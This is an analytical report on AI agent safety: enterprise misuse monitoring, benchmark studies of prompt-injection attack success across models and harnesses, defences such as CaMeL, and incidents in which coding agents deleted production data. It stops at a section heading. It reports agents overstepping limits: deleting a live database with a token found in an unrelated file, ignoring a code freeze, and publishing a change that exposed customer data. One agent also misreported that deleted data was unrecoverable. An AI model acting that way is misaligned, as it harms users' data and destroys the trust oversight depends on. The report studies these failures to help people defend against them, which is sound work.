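From June 9, 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing (Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). Many customers understood the reason but found the policy hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. They objected to Anthropic doing the review rather than to the review itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.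 Rules on confidential legal or financial material often limit who may read it, and the firms already had staff cleared to do so.

In September, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the activity data in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any warning directly to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond.

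The customer takes over storage, access control and human review, and pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. Anthropic keeps control of detection and doesn't charge for the service. Customers can choose these options separately.

The service reached public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that each warning arrives as a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. Security teams can load these cases into the software they already use for other alerts. The monitoring also covers agents that go beyond their users' intentions, such as by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider, rather than Anthropic, operates the safeguards, which adds another party to the division of responsibility.

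Sending the warning to the customer makes good sense when an outsider has stolen its key, because the customer can check whether the traffic came from its own staff and cancel the key. This works less well if the customer's security team ignores the warning, or if someone on that team is responsible for the misuse.

OpenAI took a different approach with Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses. Customers can still keep that data on their own infrastructure. The signal gives OpenAI a chance to act when a customer doesn't, but the customer must trust that the signal reveals no more than OpenAI intends.

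Anthropic also offers "inference hooks", which let a firm's security team inspect every prompt and tool call before Claude processes it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*). The hooks work with security products from Netskope, Palo Alto and Zscaler. A bank, for example, could use the hooks to block account numbers, but it would have to decide which staff have a legitimate reason to send them.

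### What firms have asked for and what they do

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. It held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Wells Fargo says its logs will stay in an environment it manages, under its own keys, while Anthropic runs the detection. Stripe plans to keep conversation logs in its own AWS environment, and the financial technology company FIS wants warnings to go directly to its security team.

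These are plans and endorsements that Anthropic published before most customers could use the product. They are good evidence that large, regulated firms want to keep control of their data and of human review. They don't show how many agents these firms run, how quickly their staff respond to warnings or how much harm the monitoring prevents. Cisco's endorsement, which accompanied the public beta, has no such figures either.

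Many Claude Code users bypassed their permission checks. These users include individuals as well as firms, so this doesn't measure how well companies manage their agents. OpenAI warns in its guide that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push staff towards unsupervised tools.

### Controls that firms cannot inspect

A deploying firm may have to answer for controls that it can't examine. In its guide, OpenAI makes the firm responsible for the outcome, but acknowledges that the firm may not be able to see some of the infrastructure behind an agent. It advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can give them.

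CoSAI goes further when a firm runs a model on rented cloud servers, giving the firm full accountability for the model's behavior and for the governance of its training data. That may be fair if the firm trained the model itself, but CoSAI's examples also include open models such as Llama and Mistral, which other companies trained. The firm can test how such a model behaves, but it can't check how the developer chose the training data.

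One reply is that a firm can test a control without inspecting it. OpenAI recommends testing normal use and realistic failures at the point where the control should take effect. The firm with the invoice agent can submit a test renewal and check that the payment system refuses it, without knowing how the model was trained.

This works well for fixed rules but less well for systems that detect rare events. If Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends no warnings for six months, the customer can't tell whether nothing happened or the system missed something. The customer could stage the theft of one of its own keys and wait for a warning, but detecting that one theft wouldn't show how often the system misses real ones.

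Suppliers can also provide evidence, such as test results and independent audits, and CoSAI lists what to request from each kind of vendor. How much a buyer can rely on this evidence depends on who did the testing and what the contract requires.

A firm that isn't satisfied can run the harness itself. It gains direct control over permissions, logs and the sandbox, but it takes on all the work of securing them, and it still can't inspect how the developer trained the model. A small company would probably secure the harness less well than a specialised supplier would.

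Firms can limit how much they depend on controls they can't inspect. OpenAI advises placing limits as close as possible to the effect they're meant to prevent. For example, if a firm's own payment system rejects any payment without an approved invoice, it will block an unapproved subscription renewal even if the model, the harness and the supplier's monitoring all miss it.

This approach protects actions better than it protects information. Once an agent on a supplier's platform has read a confidential file, the firm depends on that platform to keep the contents safe, and a limit in the payment system doesn't help. The firm would have to withhold any file it could not risk exposing, or run the agent on systems the firm controls.

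## Experiments that put the same model in different harnesses

If an agent leaks a password in a test, the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the harness. The Trajectory Labs comparison had this problem because it tested each company's models only in that company's harness. In 2026, several research groups avoided this by running the same tasks on many combinations of model and harness.

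### Four models in three harnesses

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 test cases for *HarnessRisk*. In each, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, but a message, configuration file or other item the agent has to handle contains an attacker's instruction. The cases cover six stages of use: setting up the harness, adding extensions, routine work, saving information for later, taking consequential actions such as payments, and recovering from an incident.

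The researchers ran four Chinese models in each of three open-source harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot). They ran each case three times, and every run of a case started from the same files and settings. The table gives the attack success rates, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% | 52.2% |
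| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% | 67.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% | 24.3% |
| Average | 55.2% | 42.4% | 33.0% | 43.5% |

The right-hand column shows the effect of the model, since every model ran in the same three harnesses. Kimi K2.6's average is 43 points higher than MiniMax M3's. The bottom row shows the effect of the harness. OpenClaw's average is 22 points higher than Nanobot's. In this test, the model mattered more on average, but the harness also mattered a great deal.

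The effect of changing the harness depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Moving from OpenClaw to Nanobot lowered GLM-5.2's rate by 42 points, to less than a quarter of its OpenClaw level, but lowered MiniMax M3's by only 4 points. GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models on Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest on OpenClaw and Hermes, so a firm that chose GLM-5.2 for its Nanobot results and then ran it on OpenClaw would not have been using the safest model.

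Bai and colleagues can't say exactly what caused the differences. In one case, GLM-5.2 gave away newly replaced credentials on OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request on Nanobot. They suggest that the harnesses give the model different information about where a text came from and what the user has authorised.

On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 flagged a specific security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so both happened in at least 46.9% of runs.

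The set-up stage was the most vulnerable in all three harnesses. An attack at that stage can change a security setting during a job the user requested, which makes the change look legitimate.

An AI model, GPT-5.4, judged the runs. In a sample of 360 runs, its judgment of whether an attack had succeeded matched fixed checks 89.7% of the time. Errors at that rate could explain a gap of a few points, such as the one between MiniMax M3's results in OpenClaw and Nanobot, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points.

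### Safe agents and idle agents

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it doesn't do much. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents with a series of harmless requests leading up to a dangerous one, such as removing the human approval step from a deployment policy. GPT-5.3 Codex made the dangerous change in 23.1% of cases in the researchers' own simple harness and 3.8% in the Codex harness.

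In Codex the agent rarely made the harmless edits either. Despite what looks like a big improvement in safety, its score on a measure that combines usefulness with safety fell from 68.5% to 0.6%.

Researchers can correct for this by pairing each attack with a harmless version of the same task. The agent gets credit for resisting the attack only if it can complete the harmless version. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harness Matters* with seven models and six harnesses for agents that use websites. With GPT-4o, the agent resisted 83.8% of attacks in the Agent-E harness but 42.9% in the Skyvern 2.0 harness. In their statistical analysis, the model, the harness and the interaction between them all had clear effects.

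Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the most attacks on average across the six harnesses, but in Agent-E it did worse than GPT-4o, a much older model.

Some failures required no malicious text. For example, an agent might fill in a credit card field on a course selection page, where it doesn't belong. Explicit attacks sometimes succeeded less often than these subtle ones, because their wording resembled examples from the model's safety training. Wu and colleagues blame the harnesses for not checking whether an action is necessary for the user's goal. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for current models, but the gaps between harnesses are about as large as those in *HarnessRisk*.

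### Equal skill, unequal safety

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same pairing to coding agents. It tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses on 212 risky tasks. In some tasks the user asks for something dangerous, and in others the danger is in a file or a command's output. Programs check what happened, for instance whether a fake secret reached an outside server, so the results don't depend on an AI judge.

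In Codex, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were equally capable, each completing 97.2% of the harmless tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3% of the risky tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol on 63.6%. Codex is OpenAI's own harness, so a poor fit between model and harness is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6-Sol's result. The gap was also between 28 and 41 points in the three other harnesses that ran both models. Most of it therefore seems to come from the models, and Feng and colleagues attribute such differences to safety training.

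For other models, the rate of harm depended on the harness. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and on 77.0% in Codex, though it completed 96.2% of the harmless tasks in both.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more for stronger models. They classed two small Qwen models as weak and the other nine as strong, then checked whether the same task ended in harm in some harnesses but not in others. The strong models' results varied more between harnesses. The weak models caused harm almost everywhere, which left little room for variation. Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest, caused harm on at least 89% of tasks in every harness.

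The overall rates support this conclusion less well. GLM-5.3's rate varied by 49 points between harnesses, but GPT-5.6-Sol's varied by only 7, slightly less than Qwen3.5-4B's. A strong model's safety can depend heavily on the harness but does not always do so.

The harness's instructions may explain some of the variation. Codex's instructions require the model to keep working until it has completely dealt with the request, while Mini-SWE-agent's include no such guidance. In one Codex run, the user asked Kimi-K3 to make internal support files downloadable without a login. Kimi-K3 noted in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the change. In another Codex run, Kimi-K3 took that instruction to be about finishing tasks, not overriding safety, and stopped.

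In these tests, the researchers turned off the harnesses' main protections (Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and sandbox) and ran everything in containers instead. The results show how a harness's instructions, tools and context affect a model's behavior, but not how much harm auto mode or Auto-review would have prevented.

The researchers also did not run OpenAI's models in Claude Code or Anthropic's models in Codex. Neither harness preserves the hidden reasoning of the other company's models between steps, so a model in the wrong harness would repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning.

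*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested attacks that stay dormant in an agent's memory, tools or saved files until a later task triggers them. It scored agents from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stopping an attack earlier. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 62.3 in Codex but 39.4 in Claude Code, and attacks on it succeeded about 4% of the time in Codex and 17% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the harness. If Claude Code dropped the model's reasoning in their tests too, some of the gap may come from pairing the model with a harness that doesn't suit it. Customers who used that pair would still be less safe, but the result wouldn't show that Claude Code protects Anthropic's own models badly.

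### Chemistry requests with and without a harness

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, also tested each model without a harness. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first directly and then through five harnesses designed for scientific work. Some requests were plain, and others came from an adaptive attack, which rewords a request in response to the model's earlier answers. The table shows how often the model complied in three of the comparisons.

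| Harness | GPT-5.2, plain requests | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 60% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 60% | 26% |
| Biomni | 24% | 56% | 28% |
| STELLA | 2% | 54% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 38% | 8% |

Without a harness, GPT-5.2 complied with one of the 50 plain requests in at least one of three tries. In the DrugAgent harness it complied with 36, while the STELLA harness made no difference. Newer models did better, and no harness made GPT-6-Luna more likely to comply with plain requests.

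The adaptive attack was much more successful against GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna when they were in a harness. But harnesses didn't always increase compliance. GPT-5.2 already complied with 56% of these requests on its own, and CACTUS lowered that rate by 20 points. No harness was consistently the riskiest. DrugAgent had the highest compliance rate when GPT-5.2 was given plain requests, but the lowest for the two newer models under the adaptive attack.

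Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once. No chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so the results measure whether models complied with harmful requests, but not how dangerous their answers would have been. The researchers also don't know which part of a harness causes the change. It could be the instructions, the added context, the tools or the repeated calls to the model.

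This may be partly because developers mostly train refusals on text. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that in five models from different families, refusals in conversation didn't reliably carry over to decisions about tool calls. A model that would decline to describe a harmful action may still take it when a harness provides a tool for it.

### How strict a harness should be

If models differ this much, a protection that is essential for one may mostly hinder another. One example is CaMeL, a strict defense against prompt injection that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a meeting reminder.

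CaMeL splits the work between two models. The planner writes the steps as a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder. It reads only the user's request, so a malicious email can't add a step. The reader extracts the address from the email but has no tools, so a malicious email can't make it send anything.

An attacker could still trick the reader into returning the wrong address. To prevent this, ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where the data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against fixed rules. Here the address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted. A rule might let the assistant send messages only to addresses the user already trusts, and require it to ask the user about any others.

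The protection doesn't depend on the reader resisting the attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a simplified agent of this kind can't leak private notes through its emails, whatever the reader outputs. However, an attacker who can see the contents of blocked requests may still learn something from them.

CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and users may tire of approving unfamiliar addresses. In the *ToolFence* (2026) tests, it was much slower than lighter defenses. It works poorly when the next step depends on what a document says, because the planner can't read the document.

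*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that strict limits like these add little safety to a well-trained model and make it less useful, but may be essential for a weaker one. The paper tests three models on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection.

| Model | Tasks completed, without CaMeL | Tasks completed, with CaMeL | Attack success, without CaMeL | Attack success, with CaMeL |
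|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79.3% | 33.1% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo V2.5-Pro | 76.7% | 51.9% | 20.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 0% |

No attacks on GLM-5.2 had succeeded without CaMeL, so adding it prevented none, and the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, CaMeL stopped attacks that had succeeded most of the time, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks.

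The argument fits these results, but GLM-5.2's zero with CaMeL is stronger evidence of safety than its zero without it. On its own, the model resisted the benchmark's attacks, whereas CaMeL blocks a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried yet. GLM-5.2's attack success rate in *HarnessRisk* ranged from 12.6% to 54.7%, so its perfect score on AgentDojo is weak evidence that it needs no outside protection. CaMeL's drawbacks might be acceptable for an agent that can move large sums of money, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.

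A strict design doesn't make every weak model safe, either. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it isn't meant to stop malicious users. On another benchmark, harmful requests from users succeeded against DeepSeek V4-Flash 81.0% of the time without CaMeL and 81.9% with it. CaMeL also made little difference to prompt injection in that benchmark's telecoms tasks, where harmful actions use ordinary customer-service tools.

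Li and colleagues propose designing a separate harness for each model and type of work, and they built an AI system that does this automatically. An injected instruction might, for example, tell the agent to copy a file to a hidden folder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely follows such instructions, so its harness only reminds it that tool results are untrusted and has a separate instance of the model check the action. GLM-5 follows them more often, so its harness includes fixed filters that block the copying even if the model attempts it.

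On AgentDojo, the custom harnesses also let no attacks through, and agents completed 82.8% of tasks on average, compared with 41.0% under CaMeL. The comparison may be unfair to CaMeL because Li and colleagues made their own adaptation of it for the benchmarks and used one version for every model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning.

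The custom harnesses don't offer the same guarantee, though. On a different benchmark, an adaptive attacker with 16 attempts per task succeeded on 17.9% of tasks against the harness built for GLM-5.2. A custom harness also suits only the model it was built for, so a firm that switches models may have to redo it.

### Whether a model's result carries over to a product

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a meaningful safety claim must cover at least the model and its harness together. The evidence largely supports this. In both *HarnessRisk* and *V³AST-Bench*, the same model's attack success rate differed by more than 40 percentage points between harnesses, so a rate a developer measures in its own harness can be badly wrong for a customer's.

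Some studies found much smaller effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) set in advance how small an effect would count as negligible. Two common ways of organising an agent, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several agents, changed safety by less than 2 points on average. A third design reduced safety noticeably. The averages concealed differences between models, and on some benchmarks the same design made one model safer and another less safe. In *Boiling the Frog*, attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded between 20.6% and 23.4% of the time across three harnesses. A firm can't know in advance whether its own combination of model and harness will be this stable.

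Serious weaknesses carry over between harnesses more reliably than strengths do. Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack success rate of the four models in all three *HarnessRisk* harnesses, though only barely on Hermes, and Qwen3.5-4B did badly everywhere. Poor results in a developer's tests can therefore be a good reason to reject a model, but good results don't show that the model will be safe in an untested harness.

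In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that developers can't train safe action into a model at all, because an action is harmful when it exceeds the authority the user granted, and the text the model receives doesn't contain information about that authority. They want limits outside the model to enforce it. This argument is convincing when the model lacks a crucial fact, such as which database is live. As a general claim, it is hard to reconcile with *V³AST-Bench*, where equally capable models in the same harness caused harm at very different rates. Training evidently makes safe actions much more common, even though it can't guarantee them.

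### How closely the tests resemble real work

Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks in *V³AST-Bench*. Every risky task contains a trap and most real coding jobs don't, so this isn't the rate of harm to expect in real use. The researchers ran each task four times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. They also used a small model to adjust the tasks, aiming for traps it would fall into.

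Other features of the tests could bias the results in either direction. *HarnessRisk* uses simulated payment and messaging services. An agent that detects a test may act more cautiously, or it may take more risks because it assumes that only finishing the task matters. Real firms also have controls that the tests leave out, such as a payment system that rejects unapproved invoices.

However, Feng and colleagues based many of their tasks on known software vulnerabilities and on real problems that users of Codex and Claude Code had reported. Their agents averaged 14.7 turns per task, about twice as many as in *HarnessRisk*.

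The differences between combinations of model and harness are more useful to a firm than the rates themselves, because every combination faced the same artificial conditions. But these studies probably didn't include the firm's own harness, permissions and tools, so the firm needs to test its own combination with its protections switched on.

Many firms can run such a test. *V³AST-Bench* took about 4,763 hours of running time in total for 51 combinations, or roughly 93 hours each, and many runs can take place at once. The company that puts the model and harness together, such as Anthropic for Claude Code, is in the best position to do the testing. A harness provider that offers several models has to test each one. A firm that builds its own harness can't rely on the model's developer to test it, because the developer has never had access to that harness.

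## Deleted production data and the dispute over whose fault it was

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the harness and the model came from different companies. A third company, the cloud provider Railway, hosted the data. These three companies and PocketOS, which deployed the agent, each had some control over what happened.

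### Nine seconds

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

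To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single command. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the missing reservations from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

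Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. This "confession", which led many news reports, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An angry user is likely to get an apology whatever the cause.

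The rule the agent quoted in admitting fault also does not clearly apply. It prohibits destructive git commands, which change a project's version history, unless the user requests them. The agent's command went to Railway and did not involve git. A sensible employee would see that the same caution applied, but the text Crane published contains no rule that clearly covers deleting a volume.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". A few days later, he told ABC News that he blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token and an old part of Railway's API that lacked the usual delay on deletions (Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). ABC News asked Cursor, which supplied the harness, and Anthropic, which supplied the model, for comment and reported no answer from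 either. Tom's Hardware hadn't found a statement from either company when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

### Which token, and what happened to the backups

Some retellings get basic facts wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key. Crane and Railway disagree on most other points, but both say it was a Railway token. ABC News describes Cursor as Railway's product, which would make one company responsible for both the harness and the storage, but Cursor and Railway are separate companies.

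Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. He says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. But in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says tokens can cover a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind.

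Narrower tokens existed, but Crane still has a point. The scopes Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works but not what it can do there. If Crane needed a token to manage domains for the live service, even one limited to the production environment might have been able to delete the production volume. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required.

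Before Railway recovered the data, Crane wrote in his post that the backups had been deleted along with the volume, and quoted Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway later said that the old API command had also removed the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable in its interface. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for events such as a data centre failure, whether or not a customer has set up its own backups.

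Railway had restored the data by April 27. Crane and Cooper both say this took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Both accounts of the backups can be right, because PocketOS could no longer reach its recent backups but Railway still had a copy that PocketOS couldn't see. In a support thread titled *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway later explained that it was separating backups from volumes so that a deletion couldn't remove both, which supports Crane's complaint about the design.

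The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than three months of lost data, though PocketOS and its customers still had a chaotic weekend. Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. A firm in that position has to start rebuilding by hand because it can't assume a copy exists.

### Where the deletion could have stopped

At least six things could have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse.

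| Possible protection | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model's judgement | Anthropic through training, Cursor and PocketOS through instructions | The model deleted the volume without asking |
| Sandbox or permission prompt | Cursor supplied them, PocketOS chose the settings | The command ran, for reasons not made public |
| Keeping the token out of reach | PocketOS | The token was in a file the agent could read |
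| Limits on the token | Railway designed the options, PocketOS created the token | The token gave access to the whole account |
| Delay on deletion | Railway | The dashboard had a 48-hour delay, the API had none |
| Separate backups | Railway and PocketOS | Railway had an offsite copy, PocketOS's own usable copy was three months old |

Crane stresses that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model, not a cheap one. That is a fair answer to anyone who says the firm should have bought a better model. It also shows how little a firm can rely on the model when the harness and environment allow a catastrophic action. Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code now blocks the destruction of cloud infrastructure by default, but a customer who runs Claude in Cursor doesn't get that check.

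The biggest gap in the public record concerns Cursor. Cursor's *Terminal* documentation, from about two weeks after the deletion, describes a sandbox that blocks network access by default. If a user turns on network access, the standard setting allows connections only to approved domains, which don't include Railway's. A command that needs more access requires the user's approval. If the same defaults applied on April 24, the deletion command should have failed or prompted the user for approval.

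The command could still have run in several ways. Someone may have approved the prompt, or previously added `curl`, the program the agent used, to the list of commands that skip the sandbox. PocketOS may have allowed all network connections or chosen "Run Everything", a mode without checks. Or Cursor's protections may have malfunctioned. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent ran commands despite the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

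Crane accuses Cursor of failing to deliver the protection it advertises, but he doesn't say in his post which mode PocketOS used. If the sandbox was on, Cursor's product had a serious fault, but if PocketOS had turned it off, most of his accusation would be unfounded. Nobody outside the two companies can fairly judge Cursor's share of the blame until someone publishes the settings or the session log.

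Cursor has since changed its defaults. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the recommended default since May 29 is Auto-review, which shares its name with OpenAI's system. It runs shell commands in the sandbox where possible and sends the rest to a classifier, unless the user has allowlisted them. A command like the one at PocketOS would normally go to the classifier. The classifier uses small models, currently Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Anthropic's Haiku as a fallback. OpenAI, however, found that more powerful models made better reviewers. Customers can add instructions in plain English, such as requiring approval for every command that affects cloud infrastructure.

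In October, Cursor also added a setting, off by default, that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project folder. The setting might have kept the agent from reading the token, but only if the file containing it was outside that folder, and Crane doesn't say where the file was.

The clearest fault in the chain was that Railway's API deleted volumes with no time to undo the deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had evidently recognised that customers delete things by mistake, and it already had a remedy. After the incident, it extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

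Crane wanted a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the account's owner. An undo period helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a firm might not miss a rarely used archive for weeks. A confirmation prevents the deletion, but it would also interrupt the automated scripts that many of Railway's customers depend on.

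Neither protects data inside the database. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had run a command that wiped tables but left the volume in place, and asked for the same recovery that PocketOS got. The reply called this a very different scenario, because Railway's snapshots protect against volume deletion. An agent with the database password could cause the same loss without triggering the 48-hour delay.

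Railway also promotes a connection made for agents, with short-lived tokens, a choice of projects and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and if an old account-wide token is still on the computer, it can bypass the safer connection. The PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard's protections in much the same way.

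### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Railway accepted some of the blame. Amazon had been much less willing to do so two months earlier, when the Financial Times linked Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to an interruption at AWS.

People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025, and that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment. A service customers use to examine their cloud costs was disrupted for 13 hours. Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval. They also described another outage involving a different Amazon AI tool.

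Amazon replied publicly that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, was the cause, not AI. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It stressed that the interruption affected one service in one region, and denied the report of a second AWS outage.

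The two accounts conflict over the second outage but are largely compatible on the December one, because an engineer can have too much access and an agent can use that access to carry out a bad decision. Amazon's statement explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but it doesn't address why Kiro chose deletion as a fix or whether a person doing the same job would have done so.

Amazon supplied the harness, ran the cloud and employed the engineer, so the error was Amazon's own whether it is called "user error" or a fault in Kiro. The label matters mainly for Kiro's reputation, because Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. If the fault lies in the access settings, Kiro doesn't need fixing, and customers have to be more careful with those settings.

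Amazon's remedy was more balanced than its statement. The company introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Peer review adds a second person who can catch the mistake when an engineer sets permissions incorrectly.

### Replit and later losses

Another customer had lost a production database to an agent before PocketOS did. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service that supplies a coding agent and hosts what it builds. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore it, but he recovered the data.

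Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its restore function and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin had tried to freeze the code with an instruction, which the model could ignore. With a separate database, the agent has no production data to delete during development. Replit could make this change for every customer at once because it controlled both the harness and the environment, but Cursor can't do the same for a database on Railway.

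Similar losses continued in autumn 2026, and some affected people who weren't developers. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that on November 4, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He recovered them from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files where Claude couldn't reach them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude blamed its own carelessness. Like the PocketOS agent's apology, that explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

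A larger loss in September is only an allegation. A developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Cross presents this as fact and adds that the developer had told Claude to change only a test copy. The supposed cause was a Windows junction, a folder that leads to another location, so that deleting files in the copy would delete the originals. That mechanism is plausible, but TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* traces the claim to a Reddit post that its author has since deleted.

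A case from August suggests that a safeguard can contribute to a loss. A developer was testing protections against deletion when Claude erased a 700-gigabyte home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety system had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, shortly before the deletion, and that the switch may have contributed to it. The case resembles the fallback problem in Anthropic's prompt injection tests, but it isn't clear that the original model would have avoided the mistake.

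Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits from alarm about such cases, and firms can't work out how often agents fail from the count without also knowing how much work the agents did. Still, the count suggests that accidental damage is common enough for suppliers to plan for it.

In the PocketOS and Baude cases, the data survived because a copy was stored where the agent couldn't delete it. This protection didn't require anyone to predict what the agent would do. Baude could restore his copy himself, while PocketOS had to wait for Railway.

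### Excessive access or a predictable mistake

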